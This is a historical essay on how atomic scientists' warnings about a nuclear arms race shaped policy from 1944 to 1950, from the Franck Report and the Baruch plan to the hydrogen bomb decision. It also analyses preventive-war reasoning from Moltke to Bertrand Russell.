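It is hard to say whether the approach would have worked. Bohr knew that openness would be out of character for the Soviet government but hoped that a generous offer might change it. Chadwick, who advised the British delegation at the United Nations in 1946, did not expect the Russians to agree to anything. But keeping silent did not keep the Soviet Union out of the race, because it was already interested. In the spring of 1944 the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitza sent Bohr a letter inviting him to Russia, and Bohr concluded from it that the Russians were looking into practical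 uses of nuclear physics.

### The race with Germany

Fear of a German bomb was well founded at first. German scientists had discovered fission, and HistoryNet notes that Germany quickly repaired a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which is useful in reactors, after the Allies attacked it. But by the end of 1942, according to the Nuclear Museum, the Germans had decided that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed. They continued research but never built anything like the Manhattan Project's factories.

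The Allies learned gradually that Germany would not get a bomb. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS 1994), British scientists discovered this in the summer of 1943 but made little effort to convince their American colleagues. Rotblat told Sherwin that in October 1944 Chadwick passed on intelligence that the Germans were not working on a bomb. In November an American scientific intelligence team captured papers in Strasbourg, and its head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not get one in any reasonable time.

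Groves's biographer Stan Norris notes, in a comment on Wellerstein's *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)* (2012), that Groves accepted this by about the start of December and tried to limit the spread of the news to keep the scientists working. Chicago scientists wrote in June 1945 that they had lived in "constant apprehension" of German progress until the last day of the war in Europe.

Better knowledge of the technology should also have reduced the fear of a German bomb. Frisch and Peierls had thought that Germany could hide a separation plant, but the American plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, turned out to be gigantic. Chadwick was sure that air reconnaissance would have found anything similar in Germany. Rotblat saw how much the Americans had to spend and came to doubt that Germany could do the same in the middle of a war.

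The decision to start the work was reasonable, since in 1940 nobody in Britain could rule out a German bomb and being wrong could have been disastrous. Leaving that decision unexamined once the evidence had changed was much less reasonable. Few people in charge wanted to re-examine it, because they had never seen Germany as the only reason for the bomb. In May 1943 the committee that set military policy for the project favoured a Japanese fleet as the first target. One reason, according to minutes quoted by Byers, was that the Japanese would learn less than the Germans from a bomb that failed to explode. Scientists interviewed by Makhijani had known nothing of these discussions. In March 1945 Groves recorded a conversation with the undersecretary of war in which they agreed that Germany's defeat "would remove the race element from the picture" but not the need to go on.

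### Why Rotblat left and the others stayed

Rotblat went to Los Alamos in early 1944, still intending only to deter Germany. That March, over dinner at Chadwick's house, he heard Groves say that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. *Rotblat Account* describes his shock and his talks with Bohr, who told him about the arms race he foresaw. After Chadwick's news about Germany, Rotblat asked to leave. Security officers then showed Chadwick a file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. They soon had to admit that the file was worthless, but they forbade Rotblat to tell colleagues why he was leaving, so his example could hardly persuade anyone else. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

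Rotblat's account of why he left may be a little too simple. He first published it in 1985. When he left, he was still a Polish citizen, and his wife was trapped in Poland. According to Wellerstein, the biographer Andrew Brown argues that the project pushed Rotblat out, because a dispute with the Americans over foreign scientists gave Chadwick a reason to remove non-British members of his team. Norris notes that Rotblat stayed for eight months after Groves's remark, which makes the news about Germany a better explanation. Rotblat said that this news decided the matter. He probably had both moral and personal reasons for leaving, and the officials may have been glad to see him go.

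Other scientists had also joined out of fear of Germany. When Rotblat asked why they stayed, they most often said they wanted to know whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others were afraid of damaging their careers. Rotblat thought most were content to let others decide how to use their work. Richard Feynman later said, with some regret, that in the rush he forgot to think about why he had joined. Bohr may even have helped keep people working. Oppenheimer remembered that many at Los Alamos had misgivings and that Bohr's optimism made the enterprise seem hopeful.

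The arguments for continuing were serious. Japan was still fighting, and the Americans expected very heavy losses in an invasion planned for 1 November 1945. A US government survey concluded after the war that Japan would have surrendered by the end of the year without the atomic bombs or an invasion. Historians still dispute this conclusion, and it was not available to the scientists at the time. They also could not be completely sure about Germany until it surrendered.

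Chadwick also wanted to finish the bomb before the war ended because otherwise nobody would know what it could do, while other countries would still work on one. He expected Soviet physicists to reach the same conclusions as their Western colleagues. If they did, stopping might have left the Soviet Union with the only bomb, and Britain and America would have had to trust Stalin with it.

The belief that somebody would build the bomb anyway was correct, but it did not establish when it would be built. Chadwick himself thought the project needed spare resources, which the United States had during the war and the Soviet Union did not. Stopping in late 1944 might have delayed nuclear weapons for years, though it would not have prevented them for ever. The delay could have given Bohr's talks more time, or Stalin could have used it to catch up in secret. Inevitability was a good reason to keep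 the knowledge and the laboratories, but a weaker reason to rush to finish.

### The Franck Report

By June 1945 Germany had surrendered and work at the Chicago laboratory had slowed. Seven of its scientists formed a committee to consider how the government should reveal the bomb. They wrote *The Franck Report* (Franck, Szilard, Seaborg and colleagues, 1945), which dealt mainly with American security and based its advice on a series of forecasts.

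The committee did not expect the American monopoly to last. Secrecy could protect the United States for a few years at most, because the basic physics was common knowledge and the Russians had understood it since 1940. Controlling the world's uranium would not work either, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and the committee thought it very likely had large deposits. The government already agreed that the monopoly would end. In *Memorandum discussed with the President*, Stimson (1945) had told Truman in April that it was "practically certain" that the United States could not keep its position indefinitely.

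The committee thought that having more bombs than anyone else would not make the United States safe. A weaker enemy, afraid of being outgunned, might be tempted to strike first, perhaps by hiding bombs in American cities and exploding them together. The committee doubted that the threat of retaliation would prevent this, because aircraft would have to carry the American bombs and the enemy might have scattered its people and factories. Without a treaty, the committee believed, the only protection was for Americans to scatter their people and factories too. It calculated that an attacker with ten tons of atomic explosive could destroy at least 500 square miles, so it proposed spreading people and industry so thinly that no area that size would be worth attacking.

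The committee thought that other governments would find nuclear war as horrifying as it did, so only mistrust could prevent a treaty. It warned that if the United States dropped the bomb on Japan without warning, other countries would find it hard to trust an American offer to abolish it. Without an agreement, it expected the arms race to start in earnest "not later than the morning after" the first demonstration. Other countries might then need three or four years to overcome the American lead, and eight or ten to draw level.

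The committee's advice depended on the chances of a treaty. If they were good, the United States should show the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island, and offer to give it up if others did. It might still use the bomb against Japan later, perhaps after an ultimatum, if the United Nations and the American public approved. If the chances were poor, it should keep the bomb hidden as long as possible, because revealing it would start the arms race sooner. The Franck Report also lists objections to waiting: funding for further work might run out, other countries might already suspect the truth, and secrecy might make them more suspicious.

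This advice for the pessimistic case is a rare call for restraint based on the belief that a race was inevitable. The committee reasoned that even if the United States could not prevent the race, it could still delay the start. This reasoning depended on a rival waiting to see whether the weapon worked, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, was already passing secrets about the bomb to the Soviet Union.

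### What the government did with the warnings

The Franck committee's report probably came too late to influence the main decision. On 1 June, ten days before the date on the report, the Interim Committee, which advised Stimson on atomic policy, had recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible. Compton sent the report to Stimson with a covering note that Byers reads as an attempt to blunt its effect. Four days later the Interim Committee's scientific panel, made up of Oppenheimer, Compton, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, replied that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They doubted that any technical demonstration would end the war. Chadwick later also objected that there was too little bomb material to spare any for a display.

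The warnings about the Soviet Union had a little more effect. Vaynman (2005), in *Nuclear Time Capsule*, judges that neither the Interim Committee nor its scientists seriously considered the report's proposals for international control. But Oppenheimer recalled that the scientific panel recommended talking to the allies about the future before using the bomb, and that the Interim Committee agreed on 21 June. This led to very little. At the Potsdam conference in July, Truman casually told Stalin that the United States had a powerful new weapon, and Stalin wished him luck with it.

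In the spring of 1945, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who helped to write the Franck Report, took his worries about an arms race to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. By Szilard's account, Byrnes thought that having the bomb would make the Russians "more manageable". Szilard tried again on 17 July, the day after the first test, with *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), which nearly seventy people at the Chicago laboratory signed. The signers explained that until recently they had feared a German atomic attack, against which a counterattack might have been the only defence.

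The petition put moral responsibility first, while the Franck committee had appealed mainly to American self-interest. The signers accepted that the United States might have to use the bomb in certain circumstances if Japan still refused to surrender, but they wanted Truman to weigh the moral responsibility first. They warned that the country that set the precedent of using it might open the door to "an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale". In a 1960 interview Szilard went further and dismissed the idea of a demonstration. He thought threatening violence was in a sense as immoral as using it, and that the United States should have negotiated with Japan.

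### How the Franck committee's forecasts turned out

| Forecast in June 1945 | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Other countries overcome the American lead in three or four years | The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima | Right |
| They draw level in eight to ten years | In 1955 the United States still had about ten times as many warheads | Too early |
| Within ten years, a bomb weighing under a ton could destroy more than ten square miles | Hydrogen bombs could destroy far more, though the early ones weighed several tons | Too low on power, too hopeful on weight |
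| Without international control, a race is certain | No control agreement followed, and the superpowers raced | Right |
| The race is likely to lead to war | The superpowers have never fought a nuclear war | Has not happened |
| Without a treaty, only scattering cities can protect the country | The United States kept its large cities and relied on deterrence | Wrong so far |

The committee predicted the technology and the arms race much better than it predicted how governments would behave once they had the weapons. Its estimate of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb was far better than Groves's guess of twenty years, though it had some luck, because it assumed that Soviet scientists would repeat the American work by themselves, and Fuchs and other spies helped them. Brodie's 1946 argument about deterrence has held up better than the committee's. The committee expected geography and slow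 aircraft to weaken retaliation, while Brodie thought a government could work to protect its ability to retaliate.

The committee also misjudged American opinion. It pointed out that Americans disapproved of using poison gas on Japan, and thought they might feel the same about an atomic bomb. In August 1945 a large majority told pollsters they approved of the bombings.

The Franck Report's most important political claim, and the hardest to check, was that surprise use would damage the chances of a treaty. The United States used the bomb without specific warning, and the treaty was never agreed. But Stalin had reason to distrust an American offer before the bomb was used, because he had learned of the project from his spies and knew his allies had kept it from him throughout the war.

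## Did the scientists' warnings bring restraint between 1945 and 1950?

American officials set aside most of the atomic scientists' advice before Hiroshima, but within six months of the bombing they were asking a physicist, Oppenheimer, to help write their policy. In January 1946 James Byrnes, now secretary of state, set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study the international control of atomic energy. The committee passed the work to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who had run a large federal power agency. Oppenheimer taught the other consultants the physics and drafted most of the plan.

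### How the world authority would have worked

In March the consultants published their plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report. They rejected the obvious scheme, in which governments promise not to build bombs and inspectors check that they comply. Power stations and bomb factories need the same raw materials and some of the same equipment, so an inspector would have to work out what a government meant to do with them.

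The consultants proposed taking all the dangerous work away from governments. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own and run the uranium mines, the refineries and the plants that made bomb material. It would also do its own weapons research so that its staff would recognise new dangers. Governments could still run power stations on fuel from the authority. Anyone else who mined uranium would be breaking the rules, so inspectors would not have to guess at motives.

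The authority would spread its plants among several countries. If the scheme collapsed and each government seized the plants on its own soil, no country would be far ahead. Being cheated would therefore have done a country less harm, which would have made restraint safer, as in the worked game.

The plan also relied on a doubtful technology. Oppenheimer hoped to make the fuel for power stations useless for bombs by "denaturing" it, which meant mixing in another form of the same element. The consultants admitted that a country with enough skill and equipment could reverse the process. Other scientists and Groves attacked the idea soon after the plan came out, and denaturing never became the safeguard Oppenheimer wanted.

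The United States would go on making bombs until the authority existed and then hand over its materials and plants in stages. The consultants did not think this was a great sacrifice. They argued in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that the American monopoly would "inevitably disappear" and that their plan would only end it sooner. If other countries were bound to get the bomb, it made sense to trade the monopoly, while it was still worth something, for an agreement.

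### What Baruch changed and what the Soviet Union offered

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier, to present the American plan to the United Nations, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and made several changes to their plan. He opened the talks on 14 June 1946 by telling the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". But in the same speech, *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), he said that the terror of weapons had never stopped people from using them.

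Baruch therefore wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and he wanted to end the great powers' right to veto punishment in the Security Council. The consultants had relied on openness and cooperation, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch also left mining and refining to private companies and wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources.

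Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a very different plan, which began with a ban on the bomb.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch plan | Gromyko plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and refineries | The world authority owns and runs them | Private companies run them under licence or inspection | No international ownership |
| American bombs | Phased handover of materials and plants, with the fate of finished bombs left vague | Reductions in stages, each after a further step towards control | Destruction within three months of the treaty taking effect |
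| Punishment | No automatic penalties | Swift penalties without a veto | Each country punishes violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto stays |

Each government wanted the other to take the first serious risk. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Americans would reduce their arsenal only after each stage of control was in place, while the Soviet Union wanted to ban the bomb before negotiating about control. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, thought Baruch was asking too much. He pointed out that the Soviet Union could bargain only with what the Americans didn't know about its research and its uranium, and that Baruch wanted it to disclose both before the United States gave up anything.

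*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the early survey amounted to a hidden American veto, because the United States could collect the information and then walk away. Baruch spent much of his energy on the formal veto. That veto mattered far less, because the other powers could go to war with a great power that broke the treaty regardless of how the Security Council voted.

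At the end of December 1946, ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The other delegations treated the abstentions as a veto, and the plan had effectively failed.

### Why the talks failed

American leaders had never been strongly committed to an agreement. Their army had shrunk after the war, so they wanted the bomb to protect Western Europe, and many thought it would help them in negotiations with Moscow. Groves told Congress in January 1946 that if there were to be atomic weapons, "we must have the best, the biggest and the most." Baruch and his advisers expected the United States to stay ahead for decades, so they preferred no agreement to a large concession. Truman was interested at first but lost interest by the middle of 1946 as he came to see Soviet foreign policy as aggressive. News of Soviet atomic spies had also turned many Americans against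 cooperation that February.

These officials had heard the warnings about an arms race but thought the danger was far off. Groves still usually said that other countries would take twenty years to catch up, although two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had advised in September 1944 that it could happen within four. Secrecy made it hard for anyone to challenge Groves, because he could always say that he knew things his critics did not.

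Secrecy also hid how small the American advantage was. In January 1946 military planners assumed they would have 196 bombs for a war with the Soviet Union. At the end of that year the United States had about seven. Truman was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him in 1947 how few there were.

Stalin was probably an even bigger obstacle. After August 1945 he was fully committed to building a bomb, and historians cited by Zaidi and Dafoe think he did not much fear the weapon or an arms race. He also opposed letting foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. The Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable.

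Even if both governments had been willing to agree to limits, verifying them would have been difficult. The Americans could not be confident about Soviet bomb work without extensive access to Soviet territory, and Stalin saw such access as a danger to his security. This is the conflict between openness and safety that Coe and Vaynman describe.

American reluctance explains why Baruch's terms were so lopsided, but better terms would probably have failed too. Nobody offered Stalin the original Acheson–Lilienthal plan, so historians can only guess how he would have answered. Gromyko's recollection came very late, and they have much less Soviet evidence than American. But Stalin would not accept inspectors, so it is difficult to imagine him letting an international body own Soviet uranium mines, as the original plan required. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that clearer thinking in Washington would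 not have saved the talks. They think it would have taken a much bigger change, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or a Soviet Union content with junior status.

The warnings changed what governments were willing to discuss. Zaidi and Dafoe credit fear of the bomb, along with the recent war and the scientists' prestige, with making a plan as radical as Baruch's respectable. But the warnings did not bring restraint while the talks went on. The United States kept making bombs and tested two at Bikini atoll in July 1946, within six weeks of Baruch's speech. The Soviet programme also continued.

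### The argument over the hydrogen bomb

After the first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, the United States had to decide whether to try to build the hydrogen bomb, a much more powerful weapon then known as the "Super". On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, urged an intensive effort to build it. "That is the way to stay ahead," he wrote. The physicists Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez were soon lobbying for it too, as was Senator Brien McMahon, who led the congressional committee on atomic energy.

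The commission asked its scientific advisers for their view. In its report of 30 October, the General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed an all-out effort, although its members gave a determined programme a better than even chance of success within five years. Only a test explosion could show for certain whether a design worked. Once one did, adding more cheap fuel would make the explosion larger, limited only by what an aircraft or ship could carry.

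They were not recommending restraint in general. In the same report, they called for studies of how to make more fission material and for more work on battlefield atomic weapons. Conant, one of the members, also wanted conscription and a larger conventional army, and worried that the hydrogen bomb would distract the country from both.

Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, signed a majority annex saying that the United States should never build the hydrogen bomb. They thought that it could serve only to kill vast numbers of civilians and might become "a weapon of genocide". They accepted that the Soviet Union might build one, but argued that an American programme would not deter it from trying. If the Soviet Union ever used a hydrogen bomb, they said, the large American stock of atomic bombs could do comparable damage in return. They also thought that the United States could, by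 holding back, provide "by example some limitations on the totality of war".

Acheson, by then secretary of state, could not see why an American example would persuade Moscow. McGeorge Bundy, a former White House national security adviser, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave solid reasons for hoping it would. That criticism is fair, but the majority's case did not depend entirely on Soviet imitation. If atomic bombs were enough to answer a hydrogen bomb, the United States would lose little by falling behind, and even a modest reduction in danger could justify holding back alone. The stronger objection was that this argument depended on the majority being right about how little the United States would lose.

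The other two members, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, wrote a separate annex. They called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light", but they tied American restraint to an offer to other countries. They wanted the president to say that it was wrong to begin developing such a weapon and to invite other countries to pledge not to build it. They argued that the pledge would not need inspectors, because a country would have to test its bomb and others could probably detect the test from outside its borders. If a country cheated, the United States could retaliate with its atomic bombs.

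### Truman's decision

The advice divided the commission. Three members, including Lilienthal, the chairman, opposed the programme and two supported it. Truman asked Lilienthal, Acheson and Louis Johnson, the defence secretary, to advise him, but they met only twice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, sent Truman a paper through Johnson. They wrote that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon when the United States did not, and that American restraint would not stop others from developing it. By 19 January 1950 Truman had decided that their paper made good sense.

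Truman's three advisers brought him their recommendation on 31 January, in a meeting that lasted seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, and everyone nodded. "In that case," he said, "we have no choice." He announced that day that work would continue on all kinds of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, and in March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

Truman asked what the Soviet Union could do, which left open whether Stalin would stop if the United States offered to stop too. The consultants of 1946 had also believed that the Soviet Union could catch up, but they took this as a reason to seek an agreement early. Truman, holding the same belief in 1950, saw no room for one. Four years of failed talks had made an agreement seem hopeless, and the Berlin blockade and the communist victory in China had made it politically dangerous to look soft.

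Bundy thought that Truman made the right choice on the evidence he had, but that his advisers should have given him more options than building the weapon or renouncing it unilaterally. Bundy found no sign that anyone asked Fermi or Rabi to explain their idea, or that Acheson ever studied it. The debate was secret until it leaked to the press, and few people outside the small official circle could have proposed something better before Truman decided. Galison and Bernstein describe how scientists went on arguing after the decision. The physicist Hans Bethe and eleven colleagues publicly urged the government to promise never to use the hydrogen bomb first, but by then the programme was going ahead.

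### Was there a missed opportunity?

The United States exploded its first hydrogen device on 1 November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that drew part of its energy from fusion in August 1953, and a more powerful two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955. Writers date the Soviet hydrogen bomb to 1953 or 1955, depending on which test they count.

Strauss later argued that the American decision had come just in time, because the country would have been at Moscow's mercy if it had waited for the first Soviet test. Herbert York, a physicist who had worked on American nuclear weapons, compared the two programmes and disagreed. He concluded that even if the Americans had done nothing until August 1953, they could have developed hydrogen bombs at roughly the same pace as the Soviet Union, and their much larger stock of atomic bombs would have protected them in the meantime. Bundy found the technical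 argument convincing but thought no president could have survived the accusation of letting the Russians get ahead.

When Bundy was writing, nobody in the West knew exactly when Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb had begun. Andrei Sakharov, one of its main designers, recalled in his memoirs that he joined a group working on it in the summer of 1948, well over a year before Truman's decision, so Truman's announcement did not start the Soviet programme. Sakharov also believed that Stalin would have taken an American halt for a trick or a sign of weakness and would have continued. His view is strong evidence against the hope that Stalin would have followed an American example, though it is one scientist's judgement.

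Soviet theoretical work in 1948 is weaker evidence against the Fermi–Rabi idea, which Bundy developed into a proposal for a ban on hydrogen bomb tests. The work would not have ruled out such a ban, because the first relevant Soviet test was still five years away. Both governments could have continued with theory, but neither would have trusted a weapon it had never tested. The United States had detected the first Soviet atomic test from outside Soviet territory and could have monitored a ban in the same way, avoiding the argument over inspectors that helped defeat the Baruch plan.

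The proposal had problems that Bundy does not fully explore. The General Advisory Committee strongly supported "boosted" bombs, fission weapons that use a little fusion to increase their power, and hoped to see them tested in 1951. A ban would have had to distinguish these from true hydrogen bombs, and the Soviet bomb of August 1953 might have been close to the dividing line. Stalin might also have refused an agreement that left the Americans with more than a hundred atomic bombs when he had only a few. But a ban would have spared him a race he might have lost for a far worse weapon.

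Vannevar Bush tried to revive the idea in early 1952. He warned Acheson that the first American test would destroy the last chance of keeping hydrogen bombs out of the world, but Acheson thought the programme had too much momentum to stop. Stalin died in March 1953, four months after the test. A short delay would have allowed the United States to put the question to his successors, though they might not have agreed.

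It is uncertain whether the Soviet Union would have accepted a test ban. The United States missed a real chance to find out, and Bundy claims no more than that.

### The public campaign

Some scientists advised officials, while others tried to frighten the public. After Hiroshima, atomic scientists formed groups at the wartime laboratories, and about thirty of them went to Washington that autumn to lobby. Chicago scientists founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in December 1945. The following spring, the scientists' federation published *One World or None*, a short book of essays by Einstein, Bohr, Oppenheimer and others. One essay described what a single bomb would do to New York. In June 1947 the *Bulletin* put a clock on its cover, set at seven minutes to midnight. After the first Soviet test, it moved the hand to three minutes to midnight. The clock was a conditional warning,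 since the hand could also move back.

The campaigners expected fear to produce a public demand for international control. Boyer (1998), in *Fallout*, gives many examples of how deliberately they tried to frighten people. The chemist Harold Urey opened a January 1946 magazine article with "I write this to frighten you." The office manager of the Chicago scientists' group advised one speaker to "scare them a little" and add some science along the way. A Chicago radio programme made with similar help ended by imagining the army permanently closing off the city's ruins.

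Some sympathetic people doubted this would work. Bohr wanted more emphasis on what cooperation could achieve. The writer Lewis Mumford thought people were beginning to ignore the warnings, and The Spectator (1946) wrote that June that the urge to forget was already replacing the first shock. It recommended solid information over "the monotonous repetition of emotive noises".

The scientists did help win one important law, the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, which put the American programme under a civilian commission instead of the army. But the fight over that law took time they could have spent on the international plan.

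### Did the fear campaign backfire?

Boyer, a historian who sympathised with the anti-nuclear movement, makes the harsher criticism that the campaign's main effect was probably to increase support for building more bombs. The scientists convinced Americans that atomic war would be horrific but did not convince them that diplomacy could prevent it. As relations with Moscow worsened, people who were already frightened looked for safety in a larger arsenal.

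Eugene Rabinowitch, the *Bulletin*'s editor and a leader of the campaign, had come to much the same conclusion by January 1951. He thought the scientists had left the public "half-educated" and had frightened many people into "abject fear or blind hatred". Since he was criticising his own work, his testimony deserves some weight. The surveys that Eberhart reported in the *Bulletin* in 1947 also fit his description. By August 1946, 98% of Americans had heard of the atomic bomb, including some who had never heard of the United Nations, which was supposed to control it.

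The polling gives less support to the claim that the scientists caused the demand for more weapons. In September 1945, before the scientists' campaign had fully begun, about 70% of Americans already wanted to keep the bomb's secrets from other countries, although about 90% thought the secret would not last. The National WWII Museum's *Should Atomic Bombs Never Be Used as a Weapon?* reports that nearly 70% favoured never using atomic weapons again in October, but only 17% supported international control through the Security Council in a poll that month. Many Americans therefore wanted both to keep the bomb and to have a promise that nobody would use it, and they did not need the scientists to persuade them of either view.

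Boyer also cites polls from the Korean War to show growing support for using the bomb. In August 1950, 28% of Americans wanted to use it in Korea, but Gallup found that 60% did not. By late 1951, slightly more than half approved of using it on "military targets". The difference may partly reflect the fact that Gallup had asked a different question, and by then China had entered the war and the fighting had dragged on for more than a year. Boyer says that the public overwhelmingly supported Truman's decision on the hydrogen bomb, which may well be true, but he gives no poll figure for it. None of these surveys compares people who had heard the scientists' warnings with people who had not, so they cannot show what effect the campaign had.

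Public enthusiasm cannot have caused the hydrogen bomb decision directly either, because Truman made it before most people knew there was a decision to make. Fear of public anger may have mattered more. McMahon hinted to the White House that Congress would react badly if Truman refused to build the weapon. If the scientists' campaign made voters more frightened of falling behind, it could have strengthened that threat. But Soviet spying, the Soviet test and the communist victory in China are at least as likely to have strengthened it, and Boyer accepts that outside events helped destroy the scientists' influence.

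His criticism is most convincing as advice about how to give a warning. People who hear that a weapon is terrible still have to decide whether they are more afraid of the arms race or of losing it. The scientists could offer only international control as a way out, and after 1946 hardly anyone believed in it. The Fermi–Rabi proposal would have given the public something more practical to support, but it was secret.

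If the scientists had said less about the danger, the public might not have been calmer or policy wiser. The government was already telling people about the benefits of atomic energy, and a later report for the Joint Chiefs warned that impressing the horrors of future war on the public could endanger national security. Without the scientists, Americans would have gotten much more of their information about the bomb from Groves, who told a public hearing in the autumn of 1945 that an atomic war would cause "only" 40 million American casualties.

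## When did the same fears lead to faster building or calls for attack?

Some people who dreaded a nuclear arms race as much as the atomic scientists did wanted to prevent it by attacking the Soviet Union, or threatening to, while only the United States had the bomb. According to Time's *Pax Americana*, "cocktail-party pundits" were beginning to ask why the country did not bomb Russia now. They made an idealistic case for it, arguing that if peace required a world government, a coldly calculated war was the quickest way to get one. Others did not want to attack but called for more weapons because they had become convinced that the Soviet Union was about to overtake the United States.

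### The arithmetic of preventive war

Suppose a government expects a war today to cost it 20, in arbitrary units, and a war in ten years' time, after its rival has armed, to cost 100. If it attacks now, it pays 20 for certain. If it waits, it pays 100 only if the later war comes. Writing p for the probability of that war, attacking now looks better when

cost of war now < p × cost of the later war.

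With these losses, any p above 20% is enough to justify attacking. A government that thought peace had a 75% chance of lasting would still attack, because a 25% chance of losing 100 is worse than a certain loss of 20.

Calling the later war inevitable means setting its probability, p, to 1. The government should then accept a war now that does 99 units of harm to avoid a later one that does 100. At p = 50%, it should accept no more than 50 units. The belief in inevitability therefore matters most when a war now would itself be a disaster. *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* (Blitz, 2002) quotes an American military definition of preventive war that includes the belief that conflict, "while not imminent, is inevitable". A pre-emptive attack, by contrast, is a response to clear evidence that the enemy is about to strike.

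The rule assumes that fighting now prevents the later war. If there is a 10% chance that the defeated country will recover and fight the later war anyway, the expected loss from attacking is 20 + 10 = 30, so p has to be above 30%. The rule also counts only the losses that the government cares about, which may not include deaths in the country it attacks. The value of p also depends on what each government expects. A government that expects an attack has a reason to strike first, so two governments can make a war likely by each believing that it is coming.

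### "The sooner, the better"

On 8 December 1912 Kaiser Wilhelm II met his military and naval chiefs to discuss Britain's warning that it would help France if Germany attacked. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the army's general staff, told them, "I consider a war inevitable—the sooner, the better." Admiral Tirpitz wanted to postpone a major war for eighteen months to give the navy time. Moltke replied that the navy would not be ready then either, and that the army's position would keep getting worse because Germany's opponents could afford to arm faster. *The “War Council” (December 1912)*, in German History in Documents and Images, gives this account from the diary of an admiral who was there.

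The diarist added that the meeting had "almost no results". He noted that Moltke wanted war soon but had not concluded that Germany should provoke it with an ultimatum. The historian Fritz Fischer later argued that Germany's leaders had decided on war that day. Virtually all historians have since abandoned this claim, as Marc Trachtenberg explains in a debate published by Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017), in *New Light on 1914?*

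But Moltke kept pressing for war. *The First World War* describes him urging Gottlieb von Jagow, at the foreign ministry, to seize any opportunity for war while Germany still had a chance of winning. *Van Evera on beliefs about threats to German independence (pre-1914)* reports that the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, wondered whether to bother planting trees on his estate near Berlin, since he expected the Russians to be there in a few years. During the final crisis, Moltke pushed Bethmann towards early mobilisation against Russia (*The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, 1914). He accepted that this would probably bring in France too, because he thought Germany would have to fight both countries sooner or later.

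In February 1918 Bethmann told a visiting politician, "Lord yes, in a certain sense it was a preventive war." The visitor's note, quoted in Jarausch's *The Illusion of Limited War* (1969), also records Bethmann's memory of the generals' argument that Germany could still fight without defeat in 1914 "but not in two years!" The war had gone badly by 1918 and Bethmann had good reason to blame the generals, but his account fits what Moltke had been telling people since 1912.

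Some German leaders doubted that victory would be easy. Moltke predicted in 1905 that a war against France alone would be long and tedious, and in June 1914 Bethmann thought that a world war might topple some thrones. Leaders who expected such a war could prefer fighting now to waiting only if they believed that a worse war was nearly certain later.

Historians disagree about how distinctively German this reasoning was. Trachtenberg finds similar thinking among French and Russian leaders. Dale Copeland replies that those leaders correctly expected war within days, whereas Germany was acting on a fear of decline over several years. Stephen Schuker adds that German leaders had no intelligence showing that Russia would turn hostile once it had rebuilt its army. Jervis, who introduces the debate, thinks German leaders' fears were not unreasonable. He may be right about Russian strength, but Moltke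 assumed that a stronger Russia would attack, which did not necessarily follow.

### Bertrand Russell's ultimatum

The philosopher Bertrand Russell, later famous as a campaigner against nuclear weapons, argued in the years after Hiroshima that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war. Hayhurst (1991) counts at least twelve times between 1945 and 1949 when he proposed pressing Moscow to accept international control of atomic energy. In December 1947 he wanted a Western alliance to invite Russia to join on the alliance's terms and add, "if you will not join us we shall go to war with you." He was inclined to think Russia would give in. If it did not, he thought the world might survive a war, provided the war came soon.

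Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, argues that Russell's expectation that the Soviet Union would give in makes his policy much less warlike than a call for attack. The arithmetic shows why the policy appealed to him. If the Soviet Union had an 80% chance of giving in, the threat would carry a 20% chance of a war with a harm of 20, so its expected harm would be 4. Threatening would then look better than waiting if the later war had even a 5% chance of happening. If the Soviet Union were certain to refuse, the ultimatum would have the same expected harm as an attack.

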